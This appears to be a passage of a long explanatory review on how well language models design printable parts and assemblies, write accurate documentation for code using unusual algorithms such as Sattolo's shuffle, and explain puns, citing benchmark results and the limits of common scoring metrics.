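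Even a better model's G-code would need a separate check. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026) points out that G-code can be free of errors and match the intended shape but still cause a collision, for example because someone has changed the clamps holding the workpiece. The paper therefore calls for an independent, deterministic check of the machine's movements after the model writes the code.

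Checking G-code by eye is slow. *Formalizing Linear Motion G-code* compares it to debugging assembly code, because the commands contain bare coordinates that are hard to trace back to a feature of the part. But a print can take hours or days, so finding a fault beforehand is worth the effort.

*LLM-ADAM* (2026) divides this check between language models and ordinary code. The models get narrow tasks with a fixed output format, and the system takes the permitted range for each setting from documentation. Ordinary code then compares the file's settings with these ranges and lists the deviations in a table. If the manual allows a nozzle temperature of 190 to 220 °C and the file sets 260 °C, the table shows an excess of 40 °C. The design is based on the hypothesis that language models are more reliable when code does the arithmetic.

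### A 10 mm peg in a 10 mm hole

A part can pass all these checks and still not fit the part it mates with. Suppose a peg and its hole are both designed to be 10 mm in diameter, and the printer adds 0.1 mm of extra material at each surface. The error occurs on both sides of each diameter, so the peg becomes 10.2 mm wide and the hole 9.8 mm. The peg is now 0.4 mm wider than the hole, although both CAD models match their drawings exactly.

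Designers prevent this with clearance, a gap they leave on purpose. If each surface is off by e and the finished parts need a gap of g on each side, the hole in the CAD model has to be 4e + 2g wider than the peg. With e and g both at 0.1 mm, a 10 mm peg needs a 10.6 mm hole.

Any current language model can do this calculation, but it cannot work out e from the request, because the error depends on the printer, the material and the orientation. The reliable way to find it is to print a test piece and measure it. The open-source tool in *Introducing vibe-cading, an AI native parametric model generator powered by CadQuery* stores such measurements in a tolerance profile for each printer. The tool sets each part's clearances from the profile, so the same design can fit when printed on another machine.

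Screw threads need clearance too, and they have to be coarse enough to print. An M24×2 thread is 24 mm in diameter and rises 2 mm per turn, or ten 0.2 mm layers. A standard M3 screw rises only 0.5 mm per turn, or two and a half layers, and its thread is about 0.3 mm deep, less than the width of a printed line. An ordinary filament printer can't reproduce that thread well, however accurate the CAD model is. A better design has a plain hole for a metal insert.

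### Three printable parts

In its small trial in September 2026, ModelRift asked the agents to design three parts for which these details matter: a shelf bracket that prints without supports, a two-part snap-fit case for a circuit board, and a hose adapter with an M24×2 thread. The instructions for the adapter ruled out a stack of rings, which looks like a thread but doesn't screw into anything.

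Six Claude Opus 5 agents worked unsupervised in Claude Code. For each part, one agent used OpenSCAD and another used CadQuery. They could make up to 12 versions and had the same written rules on wall thickness, clearances and overhangs. The table adds up the two agents' results for each part.

| Part | Versions | Errors reported by the software | Wrong shapes without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf bracket | 5 | 5 | 0 |
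| Snap-fit case | 13 | 0 | 8 |
| Threaded adapter | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Every agent finished within 18 minutes, and all the final meshes were clean, which ModelRift defines as watertight, connected in one piece and flat on the print bed. ModelRift measured this from the files with a separate program because it did not trust the agents' own reports.

The case caused the most trouble, but the software reported no errors for it. Every fault recorded on the bracket came with an error message that the agent could act on.

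The printed lid may not fit even if the mesh is clean. The specified clearance around the lip of the lid was 0.2 mm. If that means 0.2 mm on each side, and both printed surfaces are off by 0.1 mm as in the peg example, no gap remains. The 0.4 mm clearance on each side of the circuit board is safer, partly because the board isn't printed.

The test has other limits. ModelRift has a commercial interest in the comparison because its product uses OpenSCAD. Only one agent attempted each part with each tool, which gives little evidence of how often a run would succeed. The agents also had design rules that a casual user would probably not supply.

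### Parts that turn or screw together

Assemblies were much harder for the models of spring 2026. *CAD-bench*, an anonymous paper submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference, tested models on 17 tasks, from a plain cube to a gearbox with a right-angle drive. Its scoring programs measure dimensions and threads. For gearboxes, they simulate the gears as rigid bodies to check whether turning one shaft turns the other.

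The paper reports 32 full runs with agents from April 2026, all using GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.4 mini. The table shows how often they produced a solid for some of the tasks, and their average score.

| Task | Produced a solid | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped block | 100% | 100% |
| Flange with bolt holes | 96.9% | 90.6% |
| M3 socket-head screw | 87.5% | 51.2% |
| Spur gear | 84.4% | 34.5% |
| Simple gearbox | 84.4% | 31.6% |
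| Compound gearbox | 71.9% | 13.8% |
| Matching bolt and nut | 93.8% | 7.1% |
| Right-angle gearbox | 96.9% | 4.0% |

The agents almost always produced something for the right-angle gearbox, but it almost never worked. Tools helped agents average 14.1% across the gearboxes and the matching bolt and nut, compared with 3.7% for models that wrote the code once without feedback. Even so, no run reached an average of 50% on these four tasks.

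Much of this doesn't show in the overall scores. Assemblies count for 40% of the total, so a model that made every individual part perfectly but no working assembly would get 60%. The best model without tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.9%, and the best agent scored 67.7%.

The researchers tested the scoring on parts they had made themselves, some with deliberate faults. A correct gearbox scored 0.962. A part with a solid bridge between its axle holes scored 0, although it was a valid solid of roughly the right size. But a flange whose bolt circle was 1 mm too small scored 0.8, even though it might well not bolt on. A high score on the static parts therefore doesn't guarantee that they fit.

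Problems with the thread probably don't fully explain the agents' low average score of 0.071 on the bolt and nut, because a plausible bolt and nut with no thread scored 0.406 in the same check. Many of the agents' submissions must have had other serious faults, such as wrong dimensions or positions. For the right-angle gearbox, the paper's summary of the check lists only a faulty assembly, so it is less certain that a correct one would score well.

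### Parts that carry a load

A part that fits can still break. Engineering Bench's *Who grades the CAD models?* describes a leaderboard that tests strength with CalculiX, a program that divides a part into small elements and calculates the stress in each. The part must have a safety factor of at least 1.5, meaning that the material's yield strength (the stress at which it starts to deform permanently) is at least 1.5 times the highest stress in the part. The benchmark assumes steel with a yield strength of 250 MPa, so the stress may not exceed about 167 MPa. The shape must also be close to the intended one.

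Engineering Bench has six levels of difficulty. It reports that no model passes level 5, which involves improving a design towards a measurable goal, or level 6, which involves designing an assembly. The benchmark's page is undated and the group behind it sells evaluations, so this is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

A pass would not carry over to a printed part either. Suppose a flat plate 40 mm wide sticks out from a wall and carries 50 N, the weight of about 5 kg, 80 mm from the wall. The highest bending stress is 6FL / (bt²), where F is the load, L the distance, b the width and t the thickness. That is 37.5 MPa for a plate 4 mm thick and 150 MPa for one 2 mm thick.

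Both plates pass in steel, with safety factors of 6.7 for the thicker one and 1.7 for the thinner one. Common printing plastics fail at very roughly 50 MPa, and at lower stress if the load pulls the layers apart. In plastic, the thicker plate has a safety factor of only 1.3 and the thinner one breaks. A test like this for printed parts has to use the properties of the printed material, including the direction of the layers.

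### Hardware built in the second half of 2026

Reports of finished objects are more encouraging than the spring benchmarks. *Ever Seen Claude Use Fusion 360?* (Scheffers, 2026) describes how Lee Hutchinson had language models design a clock case by controlling the CAD program Fusion. A Qwen model running on his own hardware nearly completed one of two requests and made mistakes on the other. Claude models then finished the job. Also in July, PC Gamer covered a rack for three computer mainboards that an Anthropic employee had designed with Claude Fable, printed and assembled. People are more likely to publish projects that work, so these cases don't show how often a design fails.

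In November, Anthropic presented three more complex devices from its work with Diode Computers, a company that designs and manufactures circuit boards. Claude Fable 5.2 chose the components, laid out the boards, wrote the software and modelled printable cases. Stevenson reports that it kept track of clearances, antenna position and the fit between board and case.

Diode built three devices following Claude Fable 5.2's directions, according to EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026). When the wiring on the speakerphone's board became too dense, the model moved signals to other pins of the chip. On PCB Gym, an internal test of placing and connecting components, Fable 5.2 scored 69%, compared with 25% for Fable 5.

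Anthropic's statement that the prototypes needed no fixes covers their circuitry, so it doesn't show that every case fitted at the first attempt. EconoTimes adds that the prototypes don't show whether the devices would last or meet commercial certification standards.

These designs suggest that the gear and thread failures from April may no longer occur, but they do not prove this, since a speakerphone contains no gearbox. *CAD-bench* did not test Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, and rerunning it with these models would answer the question far better than more prototypes would.

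The newest models still depend on physical measurements. *Eurorack wavetable polysynth designed by Claude Fable 5.2* (Svensson, 2026) describes an independent project to build a synthesizer module. Fable 5.2 spent about thirty minutes on the design and software. When the components arrived, Svensson measured details missing from their documentation and found that the circuit board needed a small revision. The finished module worked the first time Svensson switched it on.

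The module was also awkward to use because the model had put the control knobs too close together. Svensson called the ergonomics terrible but accepted them, since the module needs little adjustment once set up.

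## Documenting code that uses an unusual algorithm

Svensson could measure what the components' documentation left out. When software documentation has a gap, a programmer has to read the code or ask a language model to explain it. Programmers also use models to write the documentation.

Models most easily document code that follows a well-known method, because they have learned from many descriptions of it. An unusual algorithm can differ from a well-known one by only a few characters, and a model may then describe the well-known one instead. GPT-4 often made this mistake when researchers made small changes to working code. GPT-5.2, a much newer model, still missed about one such change in seven.

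### What the documentation has to state

Someone who wants to use a function without reading its code needs to know:

- what it computes
- under which conditions this holds, such as which inputs it accepts
- what else it changes, for example the list it receives or a file on disk
- how its running time and memory use grow with the size of the input
- why it departs from the usual method, if it does

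The reason for departing from the usual algorithm is easy to forget, and a later programmer who doesn't know it may take the unusual line for a mistake and "correct" it.

Documentation can be accurate and still leave out most of what a programmer needs to know. Eghbali, Liu and Pradel (2026), in *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence*, describe a short function in a program that converts web pages to text. Its docstring, the description at the top of a Python function, reads only "Soft breaks". The function changes two stored settings that affect how other parts of the program write line breaks. The docstring is accurate but doesn't mention these side effects.

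An algorithm's name is useful shorthand for describing code, but it can mislead because it implies that everything a reader knows about the algorithm applies to the code. In *Assessing Code Understanding in LLMs* (2025), models quickly recognised even lesser-known algorithms when the function names were hidden. But they often called an antialiasing algorithm "upscaling", which describes only part of the code, since the algorithm also scales the image back down to blur it.

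### A shuffle that leaves nothing in place

Suppose a program contains this function:

```python
def shuffle(items):
    for i in range(len(items) - 1, 0, -1):
        j = random.randrange(i)      # from 0 to i - 1
        items[i], items[j] = items[j], items[i]
```

The code looks like the Fisher–Yates shuffle, the standard way to put a list in random order. The only difference is that Fisher–Yates draws j from 0 to i, using `randrange(i + 1)` in Python. For four items, i takes the values 3, 2 and 1, so Fisher–Yates has 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible series of draws. Each produces a different ordering, and all 24 orderings are equally likely.

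The function above draws j from 0 to i − 1, which makes it Sattolo's algorithm. For four items, there are only 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible series of draws, and they produce six orderings. Each step swaps the item at position i with one from a lower position, and later steps leave position i alone. The last step always swaps the first two positions. As a result, no item can end up where it started.

"Shuffles the list uniformly" is therefore a false description, but a common test, which only checks that all the items are still in the list, would miss the error because both versions pass. A better test runs the function 50 times on four different items and records whether the first one ever stays in place. With Fisher–Yates, it stays there in a quarter of runs on average, so the chance that it never does is 0.75^50, less than one in a million.

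"Puts the list in a random order in which no item keeps its place" is closer, but it still wrongly implies that the function can produce every such order. Four items have nine, and this function can produce only six. The other three swap the items in two pairs. In a gift exchange, the participants would therefore always form a single loop, and no two would give presents to each other.

An accurate docstring could read:

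```python
"""Reorder the list in place as one random cycle (Sattolo's algorithm).

With two or more items, every item moves. All (n - 1)! single-cycle
orderings are equally likely, so this is NOT a uniform shuffle.
Changes the list itself and returns None. Makes n - 1 swaps.
Used for the gift exchange, so that nobody draws their own name.
"""
```

A model could use the code to work out everything except the last line. The missing `+ 1` might be deliberate or a mistake, and the model can only find out which from the programmer or another document. If it has neither, it should describe the behaviour and ask about the reason.

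This example is an illustration, not a recorded failure of any model.

### How models describe code after a small change

Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published test to the shuffle in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*. They asked a model to explain a program in plain English, changed one detail so that the program behaved differently, and asked again in a new session. The model succeeded if people could identify the change by comparing only the two explanations.

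One of the functions returned the first element of a heap, a structure that keeps its smallest element first. After the change, it returned the last element. GPT-4 described both versions as returning the smallest element.

In another case, GPT-4 pointed out the mistake in an altered merge sort and named the correct line. Merge sort splits a list in half, sorts the halves and merges them, but the altered version split the list at a third of its length. The part of the explanation that the paper quotes doesn't mention that this change would make a standard merge sort call itself without end. For a list of two items, the split point is 2 // 3 = 0, so one part is the whole list again.

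GPT-4 succeeded on 49.3% of 150 altered versions of 50 programs written by people, and GPT-5.2 succeeded on 85.3%. On a separate set of programs, GPT-4's success rate fell with complexity, from 76.5% for single functions to 17.3% for programs with several classes running in parallel. The paper's abstract gives no such breakdown for GPT-5.2.

Some of the failures were omissions rather than false statements. When the researchers removed a return value from one function, GPT-4's explanation was too vague to show the change, but its explanation of the original function had been just as vague. The 14.7% of changes that GPT-5.2 missed may also include both omissions and errors.

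Unlike the shuffle example, Khatib and colleagues' test introduced faults into correct programs, so a model that called the change a bug was right. A model that called Sattolo's algorithm a faulty Fisher–Yates shuffle would also have noticed the difference, but its documentation would be wrong for the gift exchange. GPT-5.2 was better than GPT-4 at identifying changes as bugs, but both still had trouble separating a program's details from the standard pattern.

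### Misleading names, comments and rules

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, renamed functions and variables without changing the program's behaviour. In one version they used neutral names such as `var0`, and in another they took the names from an unrelated program. The model then had to choose between a description of the code it was reading and a description of the program that had supplied the names.

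GPT-4o-mini chose correctly as often with neutral names as with helpful ones, but misleading names cut its accuracy by almost 23 percentage points. When the researchers asked for a variable's type and the surrounding code already made it clear, changing the variable's name moved accuracy by only about three points, sometimes upwards. The paper appeared in September 2026, but the models it tested date from 2024 or earlier.

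Comments can mislead in the same way, for example when someone changes the code but not the comment above it. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) added comments that contradicted the code and asked 17 models to predict the program's output. Accuracy fell by an average of 13.5 percentage points when the models had to answer immediately. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the drop but did not eliminate it.

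Without such reasoning, telling models to ignore the comments helped little. GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 45.7% to 45.9%, still far below its 64.5% on the code without the misleading comments.

Lam and colleagues also planted plausible but wrong hints about the result. Of the three reasoning models they tested, o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, lost the most accuracy. On the harder of two problem sets, it lost 19.6 points at its low reasoning setting and 28.4 at its high setting. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, lost less than one point.

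A third approach is to change the rules of the language. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on programs written in a small C-like language and gave each model the full rules. One version of the rules swapped the meanings of + and −, with similar swaps for other operators. The model had to work out the final value of every variable.

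The table shows a selection of results from the three studies.

| Study | Change | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Neutral names | GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Shen and colleagues | Misleading names | GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 76.1% |
| Lam and colleagues | Contradictory comments, immediate answer | GPT-4o | 64.5% | 45.7% |
| Lam and colleagues | Contradictory comments, step-by-step answer | GPT-4o | 94.4% | 87.5% |
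| Lam and colleagues | Plausible wrong hints | o3-mini, high setting | 100% | 71.6% |
| Lam and colleagues | Plausible wrong hints | DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Thimmaiah and colleagues | Exchanged operators, short programs | GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% |
| Thimmaiah and colleagues | Exchanged operators, short programs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% |
| Thimmaiah and colleagues | Exchanged operators, longest programs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 26% |

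GPT-5-mini still scored 94% on the short programs when unfamiliar symbols replaced the operators. It therefore had more trouble with familiar symbols that had new meanings than with unfamiliar ones it had to look up. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled both kinds of symbol on short programs, but its accuracy collapsed on the longest programs, typically about 800 lines.

Predicting every final value requires a long calculation, so some of these errors could be slips in that calculation. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) gave models the simpler task of predicting whether a program runs or breaks a rule, and which rule it breaks. For instance, if `/` means multiplication and `*` means division, `i * 0` is an error but `i / 0` is not. Open-source models still did especially poorly under altered rules, and they did worse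 as the programs became more complex.

The same tendency can appear when a model writes code. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5* (2026) describes scripts that a model wrote for a deliberately altered version of a cryptographic message format. Some of the scripts followed the published standard instead, although the prompt forbade the model to "fix" the format. The study puts this kind of error at only 1.1%.

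Shen and colleagues cite research in which misleading clues also gave programmers a false first impression, so these results don't establish that models are worse than people at reading unusual code. Names and comments are usually good evidence of what code does, and a reader who ignored them would be slower and probably less accurate on ordinary programs.

There is also little direct evidence about the leading models of late 2026. None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and most altered ordinary programs instead of collecting algorithms that are unusual by design. GPT-5.2's large lead over GPT-4 suggests that newer models will do better still. Unlike the models in these tests, a model with a harness could also run the shuffle a thousand times and count the orderings before describing it.

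### Scoring the text

Most tests of documentation measure its quality without checking whether it is accurate.

*CelloAI Benchmarks* (Atif, Chopra et al., 2026) presents tests connected with CelloAI, a coding assistant for scientific software. Models had to write comments for Doxygen, a tool that turns structured comments into reference pages. A function's comment has a tag for each parameter (input) and one for the return value.

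The first score measures whether the model wrote the right tags. Precision is the share of the model's tags that belong, recall is the share of the required tags the model included, and F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a function needs four tags and the model writes those four plus an invented one, precision is 0.8, recall is 1 and F1 is about 0.89.

Recent models did well on this. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored an F1 of 0.95 on its own and 0.97 when CelloAI supplied related code and documents. But F1 doesn't measure what the model writes after each tag. For the function above, "`@param items` the list to shuffle uniformly" would count as a correct tag.

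To score the content, Atif and colleagues compared the comments with expert-written ones. A second model turned each text into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, and the score was the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The best result was 0.62. An older Llama model that left out almost all the required tags, with an F1 of 0.05, still scored 0.47. This score is hard to interpret because only 0.15 separates the best documentation from a nearly complete failure.

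They also checked whether a model described the same parameter consistently in two related functions. Consistency helps readers, but a model can repeat the same mistake in both descriptions and still pass this check.

Many studies use an even simpler comparison. *Large Language Models in Software Documentation and Modeling* (Radosky and Polasek, 2026) reviewed 57 papers and found that the usual measures for generated text were BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE, which mainly count words and phrases shared with a reference text. *Automated and Context-Aware Code Documentation Leveraging Advanced LLMs* (Sarker and Ifty, 2025), for example, used BLEU and ROUGE to compare Java documentation written by five small open models.

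The shuffle shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose the reference is "Shuffles the list in place so that no item keeps its position". ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the reference and the generated description, then calculates an F1 score from its length.

| Description | True? | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| "Shuffles the list in place so that every ordering is equally likely" | No | 0.58 |
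| "Moves every element to a new index, forming one random cycle" | Yes | 0 |

The false description scores 7/12 because it shares its first seven words with the reference and both are twelve words long, while the true description shares no words with the reference.

Shen and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's summaries of unaltered code scored 17.8 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, although the model could pick the right one of two descriptions 99% of the time. CodeT5, a much smaller model that they had trained for the task, scored 22.6, probably because it had learned to phrase its summaries like the reference texts.

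### Giving the model the design documents

If the code doesn't explain why it uses an unusual algorithm, a model needs another source for the reason. *Leveraging Design-Aware Context in Large Language Models for Code Comment Generation* (Mitra, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having five models write comments for nine C and C++ libraries, with and without access to passages from the projects' design documents.

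One function sorted timers by due time and used a serial number to break ties. A model's comment based on the code alone explained this correctly. When the model also had the implementation document, its comment added that the function is correct only if the serial number never "wraps", or restarts from zero after reaching its maximum. The first comment did not mention this condition.

The researchers then had 22 computer science students fix bugs in the files. With comments by OpenAI's o3, these were the average times:

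| Comments in the file | Minutes to fix the bug |
|---|---|
| None | 34.4 |
| The original ones | 26.4 |
| By o3, from the code | 19.8 |
| By o3, from the code and design documents | 17.1 |
| By o3, from the code and its syntax tree | 24.7 |

The paper reports that design documents cut the time by 35%, from 26.4 to 17.1 minutes. Most of that saving came from replacing the original comments with o3's. The documents themselves cut the time by 13%, from 19.8 to 17.1 minutes. Adding more context in the form of the syntax tree, a detailed map of the code's structure, made the comments less useful.

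The models wrote their comments before the researchers inserted the bugs, so the students could find a bug by looking for code that didn't match its comment. This is a realistic use of documentation, but it doesn't test whether a model would have described the altered code correctly.

### Writing the code again from its documentation

A stricter test is to give the documentation to someone who hasn't seen the code and ask them to write it. If the new code behaves differently, the documentation is probably wrong or incomplete. Programmers call this a round trip. Eghbali and colleagues built a system called Documentary that uses it to improve documentation automatically:

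1. A model writes the body of a function from its docstring and the rest of the file, without seeing the original body.
2. The same model compares the new body with the original and decides whether they are equivalent.
3. If they differ, the model explains how and revises the docstring.
4. The system repeats these steps up to five times. If the bodies still differ, the model removes anything from the docstring that has no counterpart in the code, and the system checks once more.

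The researchers tried this on 238 Python functions with GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model from April 2025. They then ran the projects' own tests on code written from the final docstrings. This code behaved like the original for 53.4% of the functions, compared with 34.0% when the model wrote the docstring in a single step. An attempt took about half a minute and cost about one cent.

Documentary's docstrings also helped a model predict a function's output without seeing its code. The model was right 74.2% of the time with them, 70.2% with single-step docstrings, and 58.3% with the original ones, where these existed. In a small study, 11 programmers rated Documentary's docstrings as more helpful than the originals, 3.8 against 2.6 on a five-point scale, but their tasks took the same time with either, 6.5 minutes on average.

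The weak point is that the same model writes the docstring, writes the new code and judges the result. When Documentary classified a docstring as equivalent to the code, the tests confirmed this in only 66.4% of cases. This figure is 88.9% in a later experiment in the paper, which doesn't explain the difference. The tests may have missed further errors, because the researchers required them to cover only half of each function.

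Models can misjudge whether two pieces of code are equivalent. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) examined cases where a model misjudged the effect of a small change. In 33 of them, the change replaced one comparison, such as "less than", with another that is true for a different but overlapping range of values. Drawing from 0 to i instead of from 0 to i − 1 is a similar change.

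Suppose a model documents the shuffle above as uniform. Given that docstring in a separate request, the same model would probably write a Fisher–Yates shuffle. If it then overlooks the missing `+ 1` when comparing the two shuffles, Documentary will accept the false docstring. So will a test that checks only whether all the items are still present.

A correct verdict on the code doesn't guarantee an accurate docstring either. In one of Documentary's examples, a function reads a list of the websites that may send requests to a server. If no list is set, the function uses an empty one, which the docstring describes as "allowing all origins", meaning all websites. The code shown doesn't support this, and an empty list would more naturally mean that no website is permitted. The mistake could matter for security, but the round trip doesn't catch it, because a model can write the correct empty list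 from that docstring.

A model may write the right code from a poor description by guessing what is missing, or write the wrong code from a good description. For this reason, Khatib and colleagues had people read the explanations instead of using a round trip from code to description and back.

Even a perfect round trip would check only part of what the documentation should contain. A docstring that repeats the shuffle line by line would pass without noting that the result isn't uniform. Documentary also has the model ignore implicit errors when it compares the two versions, so a missing warning about unsuitable inputs may go unnoticed. Two versions can also behave identically while one takes far longer to run, and comparing code can't show why the programmer chose an unusual method.

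Running both versions on the same inputs is more reliable than asking the model that wrote them. Shuffles have to be compared over many runs, because two correct shuffles will usually give different orderings. In 24,000 runs on four items, Fisher–Yates should produce each of the 24 possible orderings about 1,000 times. Sattolo's algorithm should produce six of them about 4,000 times each and never produce the other 18.

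## Explaining puns and other wordplay

If someone changes one word of a pun so that its double meaning disappears, many language models still call it a pun and explain a joke that is no longer there.

Tests from 2025 and early 2026 showed this tendency. In October 2026, however, GPT-6 Astra solved seven championship cryptic crosswords, which consist almost entirely of wordplay, without a mistake. The two results are compatible, because a crossword solver never has to decide whether a clue contains wordplay.

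### The steps in explaining a pun

A pun uses one word or phrase to suggest two meanings. One example from Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Pun Generation*, is "I used to be a banker, but I lost interest". To explain it, a person or a model has to:

1. decide that the sentence contains wordplay
2. find the word that carries it, "interest"
3. state both meanings, enthusiasm and the money paid on a loan
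4. show what supports each meaning: "lost interest" is the usual phrase for losing enthusiasm, and "banker" suggests money

Some puns use two meanings of one spelling. Others depend on a word that is missing from the text but sounds like one that is there. In "Life is a puzzle, look here for the missing peace", the reader has to think of "piece". A model that works only with text needs to have learned that the two words sound alike.

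Testing whether a model can recognize a pun covers only the first step in explaining one. A model can correctly label a sentence as a pun and still misidentify the word that the pun depends on or invent a meaning for it.

### Removing the joke

Replacing "interest" with "enthusiasm" in the pun gives "I used to be a banker, but I lost enthusiasm." The sentence still makes sense, but it is no longer a pun because "enthusiasm" has nothing to do with money. A false explanation could read: "This is a pun on 'enthusiasm', which means both eagerness for a job and the money a bank pays its savers." This has the form of a good explanation, but "enthusiasm" doesn't have the second meaning.

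"Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon" is a pun on "drag on". Researchers replaced "dragon" with "wyvern", another dragon-like creature. A model might explain the new sentence as a play on "wyvern" and "wizen", which means to shrivel, even though the two words don't sound alike and nothing in the sentence suggests shrivelling. This explanation is made up for illustration, but models have produced similar ones.

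The altered sentence comes from PunBreak, one of two test sets that Zangari and Marcuzzo built for *Pun Unintended* (2025) to find out whether models understand puns or only recognise their usual form. They took 200 puns, half playing on two meanings of one spelling and half on words that sound alike, and replaced the punning word in each in four ways. The 800 altered sentences, the 200 original puns and 100 random sentences make up the set's 1,100 examples. The table shows how often two of the models correctly labelled an altered sentence as not a pun.

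| Replacement | In place of "dragon" | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym of the punning word | "wyvern" | 37.3% | 25.5% |
| Synonym of the other meaning | "prolong" | 58.7% | 35.3% |
| Nonsense with a similar sound | "brag gone" | 32.5% | 10.5% |
| Random word | "tick" | 57.5% | 41.8% |

The results for similar-sounding nonsense are the least convincing evidence of failure. Someone who still hears "drag on" in "brag gone" has some reason to call it a bad pun, and Zangari and Marcuzzo acknowledge that their data may contain accidental puns. That reason doesn't apply to random words such as "tick", but both models still accepted many of them.

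The other set, PunnyPattern, tests models on common joke formulas. Zangari and Marcuzzo trained a simple statistical classifier on an older collection of puns and used it to find six formulas that often signal a pun, such as "Old ... never die, they just ...". In the older collection's test portion, 171 of the 173 sentences with one of these formulas were puns, so a model could do well on them by recognising the formula.

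PunnyPattern removes this shortcut by including 100 puns and 100 ordinary sentences for each formula. For example, "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke" is a pun, but replacing "a joke" with "chaotic" makes it an ordinary sentence.

Zangari and Marcuzzo tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Mistral 3, Qwen 2.5, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They report that average accuracy was above 0.83 on existing benchmarks but fell by 15% on PunnyPattern and 50% on PunBreak.

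These drops are relative. Across all seven models and the four main prompts, the published accuracies average 83.4% on the older collection, 70.9% on PunnyPattern and 42.0% on PunBreak. In absolute terms, accuracy is 12.5 percentage points lower on PunnyPattern than on the older collection, and 41.4 points lower on PunBreak.

### How the mix of examples affects the score

Part of the drop in scores on PunBreak comes from the dataset's composition. The table compares GPT-4o, using the prompt that worked best for it on this set, with a program that answers "pun" to everything.

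| Examples | Always "pun" | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 200 original puns | 100% | 92.8% |
| 800 altered puns | 0% | 46.5% |
| 100 random sentences | 0% | 99.0% |
| All of PunBreak | 18.2% | 59.7% |
| Equal numbers of original and altered puns | 50% | 69.7% |

GPT-4o's score changes by ten points between the last two rows, although its behaviour is the same. Anyone comparing pun benchmarks should therefore look at both the share of real puns a model recognises and the share of non-puns it rejects.

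The program that always answers "pun" does even better on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. On a balanced set its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.67. Zangari and Marcuzzo collected another 128 puns and reworded each to remove the joke. When Gemini 2.0 had to answer only yes or no on this set, its F1 was 0.73, not far above the program's 0.67.

A high score on the older collection does not always carry over to new puns. After training on part of that collection, RoBERTa, a small older language model, had an F1 of 0.93 on the rest but only 0.64 on the newly collected puns, slightly worse than answering "pun" every time.

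### Naming the words and meanings

Zangari and Marcuzzo also checked whether models could name the words behind each pun. A model earned one point for the word in the text and one for the second word that this one suggests. They found that only three of the seven models identified the pun words in more than 70% of cases. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest.

The 70% is a share of the available points, not of complete explanations. When both meanings of a pun share one spelling, a model can earn both points by identifying the word, such as "interest", without stating either meaning. Six of the seven models earned about 75% of the points or more on the older puns, but only GPT-4o did on the newly collected ones.

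To see what was wrong with the false explanations, five native English speakers examined 80 wrong answers from each of the three best models. In 66 of GPT-4o's 80, the sentence did not support at least one of the meanings the model gave. In 50, the two words were not close enough in sound or spelling. GPT-4o gave a word a meaning it doesn't have in only nine cases, so errors like the one about "enthusiasm" are less common than errors like the one about "wizen". Most of the false explanations give words their real meanings, so a reader who only looks up the words will miss the mistake.

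### Comparisons with human explanations

Models do much better when every example really is a joke. Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025), in *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, had eight models explain 600 jokes and rated all 4,800 explanations by hand, from 0 to 5 for accuracy and from 0 to 5 for completeness. An explanation counted as good if both scores were at least 4. One that correctly names the punning word but leaves out its two meanings could score 5 for accuracy but only 2 for completeness.

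Nearly all the models were best at explaining puns on two meanings of a word with one spelling. Puns on words that sound alike were harder, and jokes about news and popular culture were the hardest. The larger version of a model had about 5.5 times the odds of producing a good explanation as the smaller version. One joke referred to a 2018 craze in which teenagers ate laundry detergent capsules. GPT-4o recognised the reference, but its smaller version explained the joke as being about teenagers who are messy eaters.

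The ratings are partly a matter of judgement. Two students rated a sample of the explanations and agreed with the main rater in 80.5% of cases on whether an explanation was good.

Direct comparisons with people are rarer. For *Humor in Pixels* (2025), people read seven explanations, one written by a person and six by models, for each of 70 online comics and chose the best. They preferred the human explanation for 48 comics, far more than the ten or so expected if all seven were equally good, and a model's for the other 22.

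Claude Opus 4.1 came closer to human performance on a narrower task. In *Words at Play*, Su, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used it to draft both meanings of puns in which one spelling has two senses, then checked the drafts and corrected about 6% of them. That low correction rate probably overstates the model's ability a little, since a reviewer may accept a plausible draft that they would not have written. The task also didn't require Claude to work out which sentences were puns, because all of them were.

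A model can also miss a pun. In an example from *Harm or Humor* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified the joke "What do fat computers eat? Megabytes." as harmful and described body size as the punchline, without mentioning that "bytes" sounds like "bites". But the task was to judge whether the joke was harmful, so GPT-5.2 may have recognised the pun and left it out.

### Whether models lack information about sound

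Models may fail to explain wordplay because they learn mostly from text and don't know how words sound. The best test of this comes from Chinese, whose characters show much less about pronunciation than English spelling does.

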